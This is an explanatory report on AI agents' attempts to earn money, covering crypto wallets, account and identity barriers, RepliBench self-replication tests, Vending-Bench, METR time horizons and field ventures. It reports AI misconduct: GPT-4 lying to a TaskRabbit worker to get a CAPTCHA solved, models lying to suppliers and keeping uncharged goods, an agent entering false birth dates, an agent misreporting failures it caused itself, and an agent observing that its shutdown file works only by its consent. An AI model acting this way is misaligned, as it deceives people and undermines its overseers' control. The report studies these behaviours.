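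The bot's posts caught Andreessen's interest, but he dealt with a person before he paid. He first made contact privately to check that the bot was genuine, according to All Global News' *Truth Terminal*. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argues that he knew he was really giving the money to Ayrey.

### Tokens from strangers

In October 2024 an anonymous developer created GOAT, a *memecoin* (a cryptocurrency based on a joke and worth whatever people will pay for it). Truth Terminal had only endorsed the coin, though viral posts credited it with creating it. GOAT's total market value rose above $225 million within days and later passed $400 million. By then the 1.93 million GOAT in Truth Terminal's wallet were worth more than $832,000, according to IQ.wiki.

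The blog amistrongeryet describes how people then sent the wallet other new coins, hoping the bot would promote them too. These gifts were more like unrequested payments for advertising than donations. AI Village's donors also gave because they enjoyed watching agents, but they could not expect to profit.

By January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds of token worth about $43 million on paper, more than half of it in a single coin called BORI. Vasileva (2025), in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, explains that nobody could readily sell the tokens without destroying their price. Very little trading can produce a large value on paper. For example, someone could create a billion tokens, give the bot 1% of them and sell a thousand to a friend for a cent each. At that price the bot's share is worth $100,000, although only $10 has changed hands. If the bot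 then tries to sell its ten million tokens, it may find no buyers.

Ayrey got around this for one coin, Fartcoin, by selling about 15 million tokens privately to a buyer expected to hold them long term. Truth Terminal still held Fartcoin worth $7.4 million on paper. Vasileva does not give the sale price, so it is unclear how much spendable money the sale raised.

### Who controlled the money

Ayrey managed the wallet, so the bot could write a post asking for money but could not spend any without him. He could also change the bot's code or shut it down, and he acknowledged that it was only partly autonomous and often relied on his judgment.

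Ayrey said he would transfer the wallet to a legal entity, and by January 2025 he was planning a foundation to look after the assets. Lawyers were looking for a way to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving him with a huge tax bill based on their paper value. An AI cannot legally own property, so a foundation would still need people to run it. The title of the October 2025 feature suggests that the bot's legal status was still unsettled.

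When the story spread, one person called it the scenario that people worried about AI fear most, in which a persuasive model gets humans to act for it and give it resources. Amistrongeryet replied that the story was mainly about cryptocurrency. This seems right for the tokens, whose senders were speculating on a popular account and might have sent them to a human comedian with the same following. Andreessen's $50,000 fits the fear better, because the bot asked a stranger for money and the wallet received it. But it was one gift from a very rich man who found the project hilarious, and bots that asked for money and got nothing did not make the news.

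## Getting accounts, payment services and human help

Truth Terminal could ask for money but needed Ayrey to hold it, and agents that trade depend on people in a similar way. A business needs an email address, a website, a bank account and a way to take card payments, and often a registered company and a lease. In the experiments described so far, people supplied nearly everything that involved an identity check or a signature. The agents themselves mostly got things from providers that ask new customers few questions.

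### Who supplied what

| Needed for trading | What people supplied | What agents got for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Email | An address in nearly every experiment | Quinn bought a second mailing service, which soon blocked it |
| Web address and hosting | Hosting for Andon Labs' fifteen online businesses | Quinn used a web address that apparently came with its email service |
| Phone number | Luna's number | None; the App Store agent invented one |
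| Bank account | Accounts for Luna, Saul, the seven later Bottleneck Labs agents and the fifteen businesses | None |
| Card processing | Stripe accounts for the seven agents and the fifteen businesses | None |
| Advertising account | Unclear for the fifteen businesses, which used Google Ads | Saul tried Apple and Meta, but login errors held it up |
| Company | Andon Labs, for the shop and the café | None |
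| Lease | Andon Labs signed both | None, though Luna claimed to have signed one |
| Utilities and suppliers | Money and a company name | Luna ordered internet and trash collection; Mona opened accounts with wholesalers |
| Other online services | Identity details for AI Village's merchandise shops | Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened a donation page; Saul opened an account with TestFi |

The agents had the most success with providers that wanted customers and had little to lose. A wholesaler that opens an account for a café can stop deliveries if the bill isn't paid, but a bank is legally required to find out who its customers are, however small the account.

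Agents could not always use the accounts they had. According to Bottleneck Labs, Saul tried three ways to pay TestFi for its testers before emailing to ask for bank transfer details. It first created a virtual card through its bank, but a fault in the bank's service kept it from getting the card's security code. It then tried AgentCard, a debit card made for AI agents, but its session had expired and it mistakenly logged back in with the wrong email address, which opened an empty wallet. Finally, it tried to pay from the bank account through Stripe, but that required a login, and Bottleneck Labs had given it only the keys that let software use the bank.

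### Bot checks, identity checks and contracts

The most common barrier, and the easiest for experimenters to remove, is a CAPTCHA or a similar test. Bottleneck Labs removed it in its second experiment by supplying better browser tools. These tests can also block bots that a site's owner has approved. The founder of the patients' forum had given Saul permission to promote the app, but an automatic check by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, stopped Saul from posting.

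Identity checks are harder to get past honestly. Banks and payment companies must know who their customers are, mainly to prevent money laundering and fraud. In the United States, a bank opening an account for a person has to collect a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number. For a company account, the bank generally has to identify the people who own or control the company. An AI agent has none of these details, however capable it is.

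Terms of service cause a related problem because they are usually written for an adult who can make a contract, or someone with authority to make one for a company. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept any such terms for this reason.

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or be a party to a contract. But an agreement that an agent makes can bind the person or company using it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by nearly all US states, allows software to form a contract even if no human reviews its actions. So when Luna agreed on terms with a local artist, the artist could have a valid contract with Andon Labs.

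Courts have also been unwilling to treat software as responsible for itself. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some American company laws would let software control a company with no human members. Other lawyers dispute this. Even if Bayern is right, someone would have to set the company up, and a bank would probably want to know which person controls it.

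### A business that waited for its owner

In a small public experiment from autumn 2026, an AI called Tally had $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000 through a business called Running Unattended. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* says that the human owner first set up the accounts, which "an AI legally can't do", then handed over a prepaid card and stepped back. The owner's rules banned spam, fake reviews and pretending that a human was behind the business.

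Tally worked in short scheduled sessions, with text files as its only memory between them. It began by selling a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. On the second day it found another AI selling similar kits. That AI's website still showed no revenue after about 200 days.

During the second week, Tally switched to selling visual effects for Godot, free software for making video games. Running Unattended's *Week 2 of an AI-run business* (2026) reports that Tally made this choice after comparing 27 ideas. It looked for products that people already bought and that it could sell while openly saying an AI had made them. One comparable pack had raised about $11,700 from 642 buyers on itch.io, a marketplace for independent games. In three days Tally built two packs, one free and one costing at least $6, and tested them in two versions of Godot.

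Then Tally tried to open an account on itch.io, which blocked its browser at sign-up. It needed the owner to list the paid pack there. He had not replied on Slack since the second day, though he had carried out one of its requests without answering. Tally put the pack on its own website the next morning. Itch.io already had customers for this kind of product, while the website had only 131 visitors in the first two weeks, counting people again for each day they visited.

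The missing account was only part of the problem. Two strangers opened a checkout for the pack and left without paying, possibly because the page promised a download by email "within a few hours" instead of immediately. An agent that needs a person for one task can also easily act as if the whole business has to wait. Tally ended most of its sessions after about four minutes, when an hour was normal, usually noting that the remaining work depended on the owner. It later admitted that it could have spent the time looking for other ways to reach customers.

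By October 12, day 15 of the experiment, Tally had earned and spent nothing. It considered the $10,000 target out of reach and estimated its likely revenue by the November 26 deadline at $0 to $500. These figures come from Tally's own reports, but an AI has little reason to make up a lack of sales, and the reports include embarrassing details, such as a false promise of immediate delivery in its terms of sale.

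The owner could have avoided much of the delay by opening accounts on the main marketplaces before the 60 days began. That help would have been reasonable, since a human employee would also expect the company to provide them. It would also have better tested whether anyone wanted what Tally made.

### Payment services for agents

Payment companies began building products for agents in 2025, mostly so that agents could shop on people's behalf. That April, Visa and Mastercard announced services in which an agent pays with a digital substitute for a customer's card number, within limits the customer sets. In September, Google published a protocol for keeping signed records of what a customer authorized an agent to buy, and OpenAI and Stripe introduced a way to buy from shops inside ChatGPT. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had launched x402 in May, which lets software pay for a web service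 without first opening an account there. The payments are made in *stablecoins*, cryptocurrencies meant to keep a fixed value.

*AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, introduced Account for Agent, a business account that agents can use to move money under set permissions. The account belongs to the business, although the article's title suggests it belongs to the agent.

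The same month, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, conditionally approved three new trust banks: Agora, Bastion and Catena. PYMNTS's *OCC Opens Three Bank Doors to Stablecoins and AI Agents* (2026) presents the approvals as an opening for stablecoins and agents. Catena has the clearest connection to agents, since its founders said in 2025 that they were building a financial institution for them. A trust bank looks after customers' assets, but approval does not make an agent a customer with its own legal rights.

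PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues against assuming that agents will need their own money. This makes sense for a large company, which could let a thousand agents buy supplies from one account, each up to a set limit, and cancel an agent's permission without having to recover money from it. A thousand separate balances would be harder to watch and would leave cash idle.

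In all these arrangements, a person or company remains responsible for the account. If someone had paid one of Quinn's invoices, they would have had to seek a refund from Bottleneck Labs or through the payment company, because Quinn had no money of its own. Spending limits protect the owner from an agent's bad purchases but do little to protect strangers whom the agent bills or misleads.

Most of these products also make it easier for an agent to spend money than to earn it. An agent that sells things still needs an account that can receive card payments, and the provider will want to know who is behind the business. Cryptocurrency is a partial exception, since software can create a wallet and receive coins without an identity check. But exchanges usually check identity before converting coins to ordinary money, and most customers for funeral programs or coffee don't pay in cryptocurrency.

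### Testing whether models can get resources

Researchers tested these abilities before agents had bank accounts. In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center (whose evaluation team later became METR) tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 needed a CAPTCHA solved, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

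The story became famous as an example of an AI deceiving a person to achieve a goal. GPT-4 did lie, after reasoning that it should not reveal that it was an AI. But it could not use a browser, so a researcher carried out its actions and gave it some help. The Center found that the version it tested was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without help. Three years later, Luna answered honestly when a job applicant asked why its camera was off, but two conversations with different models are too few to show a trend.

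In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a much more systematic set of tests called *RepliBench*. It measures whether an AI can copy itself without permission, and divides that ability into four parts: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copying itself onto new computers, and staying on them. The Institute wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and gave them to five models.

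The models could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled with identity checks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine when the Institute counted only the hardest version of each task. The Institute concluded that none of the models was yet a credible threat.

Those rates count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, which is a generous standard. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time would pass it more often than not, since

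1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52.

Ten attempts are reasonable for a programming task, where a failed attempt does little harm. They are less realistic for opening a bank account, because a bank that rejects a suspicious application may refuse the next one or report it.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the Institute reported that the best models succeeded on about 60% of its self-replication tests, up from about 5% for models from 2023. The tests included simplified versions of the identity checks that financial services use. The Institute added that in the real world a model would have to complete several such steps in a row without anyone noticing, and that models did not yet seem able to do this. If a task had five independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, a model would complete all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Models have become much more capable since the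 report, so a new run would probably give higher scores.

These tests measure whether a model can do something when a researcher asks it to, in an environment built for testing. The field experiments mostly skipped the same steps by supplying the accounts. So there is little evidence of how well a current model would get through real checks by itself, and researchers have good legal and ethical reasons not to let one try with false documents.

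### Unable, forbidden or unwilling

An agent may lack an account because it cannot get one, because someone has forbidden it to have one, or because it declines to get one. A table of results does not show which reason applies, but the reason affects how likely the limit is to last.

Tally could not sign up to itch.io with the browser it had. Limits like this tend to disappear as models and tools improve. Other limits are rules, which last as long as people enforce them. Anthropic forbade its office shopkeeper to make payments, and an agent cannot legally hold a lease in its own name, however capable it is. An owner can lift some of these limits in a minute by giving the agent a payment card.

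The Claude agents in AI Village declined to tick boxes saying they were not robots. Such refusals depend on how a company trained its model, and another model may behave differently. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, entered false birth dates, which Claude Fable 5.2 would not do. A developer could also train a model not to refuse, so anyone estimating what agents could do if misused should not count on refusals.

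Experimenters could separate the three by recording, at each obstacle, whether the agent tried, what stopped it and whether it had permission. They could then remove one limit at a time. If Astra opened accounts once it had permission to accept the terms, its earlier refusal would seem to reflect caution about its authority rather than a lack of skill.

Tally made a similar distinction about the controls on itself. Its owner can stop it by creating a file named STOP, but on the second day Tally pointed out that when it runs in the cloud, the file works only because it chooses to obey it. The limits that did not depend on its cooperation were the $100 on the prepaid card and the narrow permissions on its accounts.

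## The same models in simulations and on well-specified work

Agents in the field experiments often had no customers, or no account on the site where the customers were, so it is hard to tell how much their decisions contributed to the losses. Tests that supply the customers and accounts isolate those decisions better, and models have improved on such tests very quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had done at least as well as a paid professional on 41.3% of a set of freelance projects. Three weeks later the same model started five online businesses, and all lost money.

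### A simulated year of vending

In Backlund and Petersson's original Vending-Bench, from February 2025, a model started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. The model looked up wholesalers, ordered by email, stocked the machine and set prices. A second language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determined how much customers bought.

The formula gave each product a reference price, a level of sales at that price, and an *elasticity*, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a soda costs the agent $1, has a reference price of $2, and sells ten cans a day at that price with an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 10%, to $2.20, cuts average sales by 15%, to 8.5 cans a day. Daily profit rises from $10 to $10.20 (8.5 × $1.20). The program also adjusted sales for the weather, the season and the day of the week.

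Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. The only person who tried the simulation ended with $844 after five hours. But even the best models had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025, is harder than the original. Andon Labs drew on its experience with real machines to add suppliers that try to cheat the agent, late deliveries, suppliers that go out of business, and customers who demand refunds. It also gave the agents better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over several runs, so unsold stock does not count. A run ends early if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

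The best score nearly tripled in ten months, from Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478 in November 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 by September 2026. In between, Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February, and Claude Opus 5 had $11,182 by August, when Vending Times covered its results in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

The best score is still only a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the lab's figure as roughly $63,000 a year, which is an estimate and not a score that a person achieved. Andon Labs calculates that the best score has been rising by $822 a month. At that pace, models would need nearly five more years to reach $63,000.

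Unlike most of the real ventures, these simulated businesses earned far more than their models cost to run. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the inference cost of a simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which finished with $14,428. Net of inference and the starting $500, Astra made about $14,200 and Sol about $13,800.

### Customers who arrive by themselves

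The simulated vending machine already stands on a San Francisco street, and people will buy from it if its goods are reasonably priced. The agent starts with an email address and a bank account, and it does not have to advertise, build a website or persuade anyone that the business is real. Deliveries arrive at a storage room and go straight into its inventory, so nobody has to meet them with a key, as someone did for the café's Sunday delivery. A model can therefore score well without several of the skills that the real ventures most needed.

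The standard version also has no competitors, whereas an online shop that sells funeral programs has them from its first day. When Andon Labs put three models' machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, about 27% less than it made alone. Grok 4.7's average fell by a quarter and Claude Opus 5.5's by an eighth.

Some of the simulated profit also comes from behavior that could lose money in a real business. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had requested and been refused. The new supplier matched it. Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refund requests, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. A real supplier might stop dealing with a company that did this, and a customer can dispute a card payment. But models don't need to lie to do well, since Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra,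 the top scorer, never lied.

A simulation can also understate a model's ability if the model doubts that the business is real. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) ("AI runs a vending machine for a year: Claude guesses it is in an exam and comes 12th") reports that Fable 5.2 recalled from the original paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed, and it thought customers' complaints were exam questions. It also bargained weakly and ordered too little at a time to get wholesale prices. Fable 5.2 probably still made more than Fable 5.1, which made $5,422, because finishing 12th required more than $7,500 if the September scores still stood.

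Nobody has shown that suspicion of being in a test caused the small orders. That suspicion could instead lead a model to take more risks, because it would think the money isn't real.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon covers many kinds of task with a single number. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. The model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

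p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12 hours. Models still fail half of their attempts at tasks as long as their horizon, so the horizon is a lenient standard for someone running a business. If *β* were 0.86, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 2.4 hours and 95% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes.

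The 12-hour figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already warned that the latest models could do nearly all of its tasks, so few tasks could still distinguish between strong models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with evidence on publicly available models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says that METR added much longer tasks and that the earlier plot had shown horizons doubling every four months. If that pace held after Opus 4.6, the best models would have had horizons of roughly 60 hours by late November.

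Two independent analyses support the general trend more than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

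Running a business for three days is not obviously too long a task for models like these. A person working eight hours a day would put in 24 hours, well within a 60-hour horizon. But METR measures length using tasks that skilled people can complete, and no one has shown that a skilled person can make a profit in 77 hours under Andon Labs' rules, so the task may be extremely hard even though it is short.

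### Messier tasks

METR's original paper on time horizons, from March 2025, tested whether models do worse on less tidy work. The researchers scored their longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", including limited resources, mistakes that cannot be undone, an environment that changes while the agent works, and opponents who exploit poor decisions. Each extra feature lowered models' success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for task length. However, models improved about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half.

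The tasks averaged 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than eight. By a rough count, an online shop would have at least nine, including limited money, changing demand, irreversible purchases and no automatic check on whether a decision was right. Because the tasks had fewer of these features, we can't use the measured effect to predict how well models would run a shop. The effect does suggest that models would succeed much less often than their horizons imply, but that their success rate would still rise as models get better.

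In July 2025, METR also found that horizons in mathematics and science questions were doubling at least as fast as those in software. Horizons for tasks done through a computer's screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though growing at a similar rate. Agents that sign up for services and manage advertisements do many of these tasks, and the early agents in AI Village often missed the buttons they were trying to click.

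For its November update, METR added tasks that require more judgment. In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Newsroom America reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test is like choosing a product to sell, because nobody specifies what to make and the value of the result depends on whether other people want it.

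### Freelance projects with the client already found

Of the bounded tests, the Remote Labor Index, which Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is the closest match to the field experiments. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). A model gets the client's brief and files and has to produce finished work, which human graders compare with what a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good.

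The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% within eight months, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Center gave these models stronger scaffolding than their predecessors, so better models account for only part of the rise. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

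The average project was worth $600. If the projects Fable 5.2 could do were worth that much on average, clients would have paid about $59,000 for them, more than 80 times what its five businesses took in. The gap is mostly because each project in the index already had a client who had described the work and agreed on a price. A new freelancer has to find clients and convince them without any reviews.

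Failures also hurt a freelancer, whereas a model loses nothing in the index when graders reject its work. An agent with a 41.3% success rate would have a 7% chance (0.413³) of satisfying all of its first three clients. Dissatisfied clients might demand refunds or leave bad reviews that make the next job harder to win. An agent could avoid some of this by accepting only jobs it was likely to do well, but the index does not test whether it can recognize them.

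Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expected progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness. But they warned that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do all the work of a profession.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, which require gathering more context and using more judgment. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee.

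*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures, caused by its own setting, as a key finding about the models it was testing.

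The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks. Epoch dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that work.

Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including the two that would soon run Andon Labs' online businesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and to prefer their own output to better work by people. Both habits would hurt a business that has to change its product or advertising when nobody buys.

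### Bounded scores beside field results

Several models have taken both kinds of test. The table names the model version when a score belongs to an earlier one.

| Model | Vending-Bench 2 | Remote Labor Index | Epoch staff tasks | Field result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12th place | 41.3% | 82% | Online businesses: 11 sales, average loss $203 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $15,515 (GPT-6 Astra) | about 21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 65% | Online businesses: no sales, average loss $89 |
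| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | – | – | Two Bottleneck Labs runs: no revenue |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | 6.3% | – | Managed the café in June 2026: no profit |
| Grok 4.5 | $3,887 | – | – | One Bottleneck Labs run: no revenue from customers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3,839 | 2.1% | – | Office shops: few loss-making weeks by late 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $574 | 0.8% | – | Merchandise shop: $22 profit |

The two models with the lowest scores have some of the best financial results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's shop carried no stock, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an office full of customers. The newer models had to find buyers and pay to reach them. Because of these differences between the experiments, the table can't isolate the effect of the models' skill and isn't evidence that better models do worse in business.

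The fairest comparison is between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks and in the online businesses. Andon Labs and Epoch tested the same versions within two weeks of each other, and each gave both models the same work. Fable did better on Epoch's tasks and sold more in the online businesses, but Astra lost less money. With only two models, the one that did better on the tasks would also sell more half the time by chance.

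Vending-Bench 2 and the office shop are the most alike, since both grew out of the first simulation. But the office agent had human help and hostile customers, and Anthropic published no dollar figure for the shop's profit, so the shop's results cannot confirm that a $3,839 result in the simulation predicts how an agent would do in a real office.

Comparing a simulated year's balance with a three-day loss exaggerates the gap. GPT-6 Astra averaged about $41 a day in the simulation, which comes to $132 over the contest's 77 hours, and it probably earned much less than that in the first few days of the simulated year. Its successor lost $89 per online business. The difference is therefore at most about $220 per business, and a good part of it could be because the contest was so short.

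## Why most of the ventures lost money

The table lists the ventures in which agents tried to take in real money. Operating results leave out the cost of running the model, except where that cost is unclear.

| Venture (model) | Date and length | Starting capital | Revenue | Operating result | What people did | Costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HustleGPT (GPT-4) | March–April 2023, about a month | $100, plus investors' money | $130 | about +$53 after the first day's costs | Everything except deciding | Owner's time, later spending |
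| Anthropic shop, phase one (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | Spring 2025, about a month | Unpublished | Unpublished | about −$200 | Restocked, acted as wholesalers | Unclear |
| Anthropic shops, phase two (Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) | Second half of 2025 | Unpublished | $2,649 in part of one quarter | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Approved purchases, delivered goods | Unclear |
| Seven office machines (six models) | To August 2025 | Unpublished | over $14,000 | No meaningful profit | Intervened regularly | Unclear |
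| Wall Street Journal machine (Sonnet 3.7, then 4.5) | Late 2025, three weeks | $1,000 | Unpublished | Loss of hundreds of dollars | Stocked it, approved early purchases | Staff time, inference |
| Andon Market (mainly Sonnet 4.6) | From April 2026 | $100,000 | Unpublished | No profit after four months | Signed the lease, served customers, corrected decisions | No accounts published |
| Andon Café (Gemini, then GPT-5.5) | From April 2026 | $21,000 or more | $5,700 in the first month | No profit by November | Signed the lease, made the coffee | Inference |
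| AI Village charity drive (seven models) | Spring 2025, 66 hours | $0 | $1,984 in gifts | Not applicable | Viewers advised and donated | Computing, staff time |
| AI Village shops (four models) | Summer 2025, 31 hours | $0 | $979 | +$255 | Lent identity details, solved CAPTCHAs | Computing, staff time |
| AI Village charity drive (newer models) | April 2026, about three weeks | $0 | $510 in gifts | Not applicable | Corrected the target, restricted outreach | Computing, staff time |
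| GutCheck app (GPT-5.6 Sol) | July 2026, 24 hours | $350 | $0 | −$99.50 | Set up accounts | Inference, about $348 |
| Seven start-ups (seven models) | August 2026, 72 hours | $2,100 | $0 | −$360 | Set up accounts, halted two runs | Inference, about $2,800 |
| Alpha Arena, first season (six models) | Autumn 2025, 17 days | $60,000 | Not applicable | about −$16,800 | Opened accounts, wrote the trading rules | Inference |
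| Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 (eight models) | Late 2025, two weeks | $320,000 | Not applicable | about a third lost | The same | Inference |
| Truth Terminal (a chatbot) | From June 2024 | $0 | about $50,000 in bitcoin, plus tokens | Unclear | Managed the wallet | Owner's time, computing |
| Running Unattended (Tally) | First 15 days, autumn 2026 | $100 | $0 | $0 | Opened accounts, then rarely replied | Inference |
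| Fifteen online businesses (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon) | Late 2026, 77 hours | $15,000 | $826 | −$2,742 | Supplied accounts, received requests for help (21 from Astra alone) | Inference |

Researchers and reporters have offered several explanations for these results, and most of them fit some rows much better than others.

### Poor memory and judgement over long runs

Poor memory may help explain the problems at the café and the gift shop. Mona, which ran the café, reordered supplies it had already bought, and Luna, which ran the gift shop, lost track of the staff handbook it had written. Memory is a less likely explanation for the fifteen online businesses, because an agent with a poor memory should do worse the longer it works, and these businesses lost money within 77 hours.

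The strongest models also no longer get worse over long simulations. A simulated year of vending takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and Andon Labs reports that the top models keep using tools at a steady rate throughout. This result only shows what models can do with decent record-keeping software, because the simulation includes note-taking and reminder tools, and a model running a café without them could still forget to order bread.

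Bad judgement can cause losses within a few hours. Santa Picked Up, one of Fable's businesses, paid far more to win each order than the order was worth, and Fable could have seen this without remembering much. Better judgement would have made several losses smaller, but stopping a hopeless advertising campaign does not bring in customers.

### Training to please people

In the office shops and the newsroom machine, customers could bargain with the agents, and they got discounts, free goods and a PlayStation that way. Anthropic suspected that the models gave in because they were trained to be helpful. If so, losses should be worst where customers can bargain with the agent. Anthropic also found that better prompts reduced unwise discounts, so the habit can be managed at least partly without retraining.

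Eagerness to please customers poorly explains the losses at most of the 2026 ventures. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' experiments had almost nobody to please, and two of them pestered strangers until people complained. Fable's buyers came through advertisements, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they negotiated lower prices. Luna refused to give a visitor a discount on a hoodie. Neon did promise customers things it did not have, so the habit has not disappeared, but Neon had only one sale on which such a promise could have lost it money.

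### Missing tools and procedures

The office shop is the main evidence that better tools and procedures help, although Anthropic changed the model during the same months.

GPT-5.6 Sol earned nothing in either of its two runs. In July a faulty banking service, which Bottleneck Labs admits it had not tested adequately, held the agent back. In August it had better tools but no existing app to sell. The fifteen online businesses also lost money, even though they were well equipped.

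Tools and procedures seem to reduce waste in a business that already has customers. They did much less for the ventures that had none.

### Too few customers

Twenty-four of the ventures had to find most or all of their customers among strangers online: the GutCheck app, Bottleneck Labs' seven start-ups, Tally's business and the fifteen that Andon Labs launched. Together they took in $826, an average of about $34 each. A year earlier, AI Village's four merchandise shops took in $979 with weaker models and no advertising budget, because people who watched the agents bought their shirts.

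Donations to the charity drives fell even though the newer agents made better websites and videos. Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to viewers' waning excitement. HustleGPT and Truth Terminal also got their money from people who were following their stories.

This explanation fits more of the ventures in the table than any other, but not the two largest. Mona had 50 to 80 customers a day at first, and Luna had national press coverage. Neither made a profit, so both must have had another problem.

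Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with AI. *I spent $220 on Google app ads* (Abe, 2026) describes a developer's two-week promotion of his puzzle app, Dayzle. Google billed him for 56 installations. He traced 33 of them to what was probably a bot farm, and only 13 came from real people, at about $17 each. His app was finished and working, and he understood advertising figures well enough to find the likely fraud. This is only one developer's experience, but it suggests that an agent with a few hundred dollars for advertising can't expect many users even if it spends the money sensibly.

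### Legal and platform barriers

Some agents clearly lost a sale or a way to reach people because of limits on what they could access or do. Tally could not open an account on the marketplace where people buy the kind of product it had made. Websites blocked Saul for most of a day, and AI Village's staff barred its agents from writing to strangers without permission.

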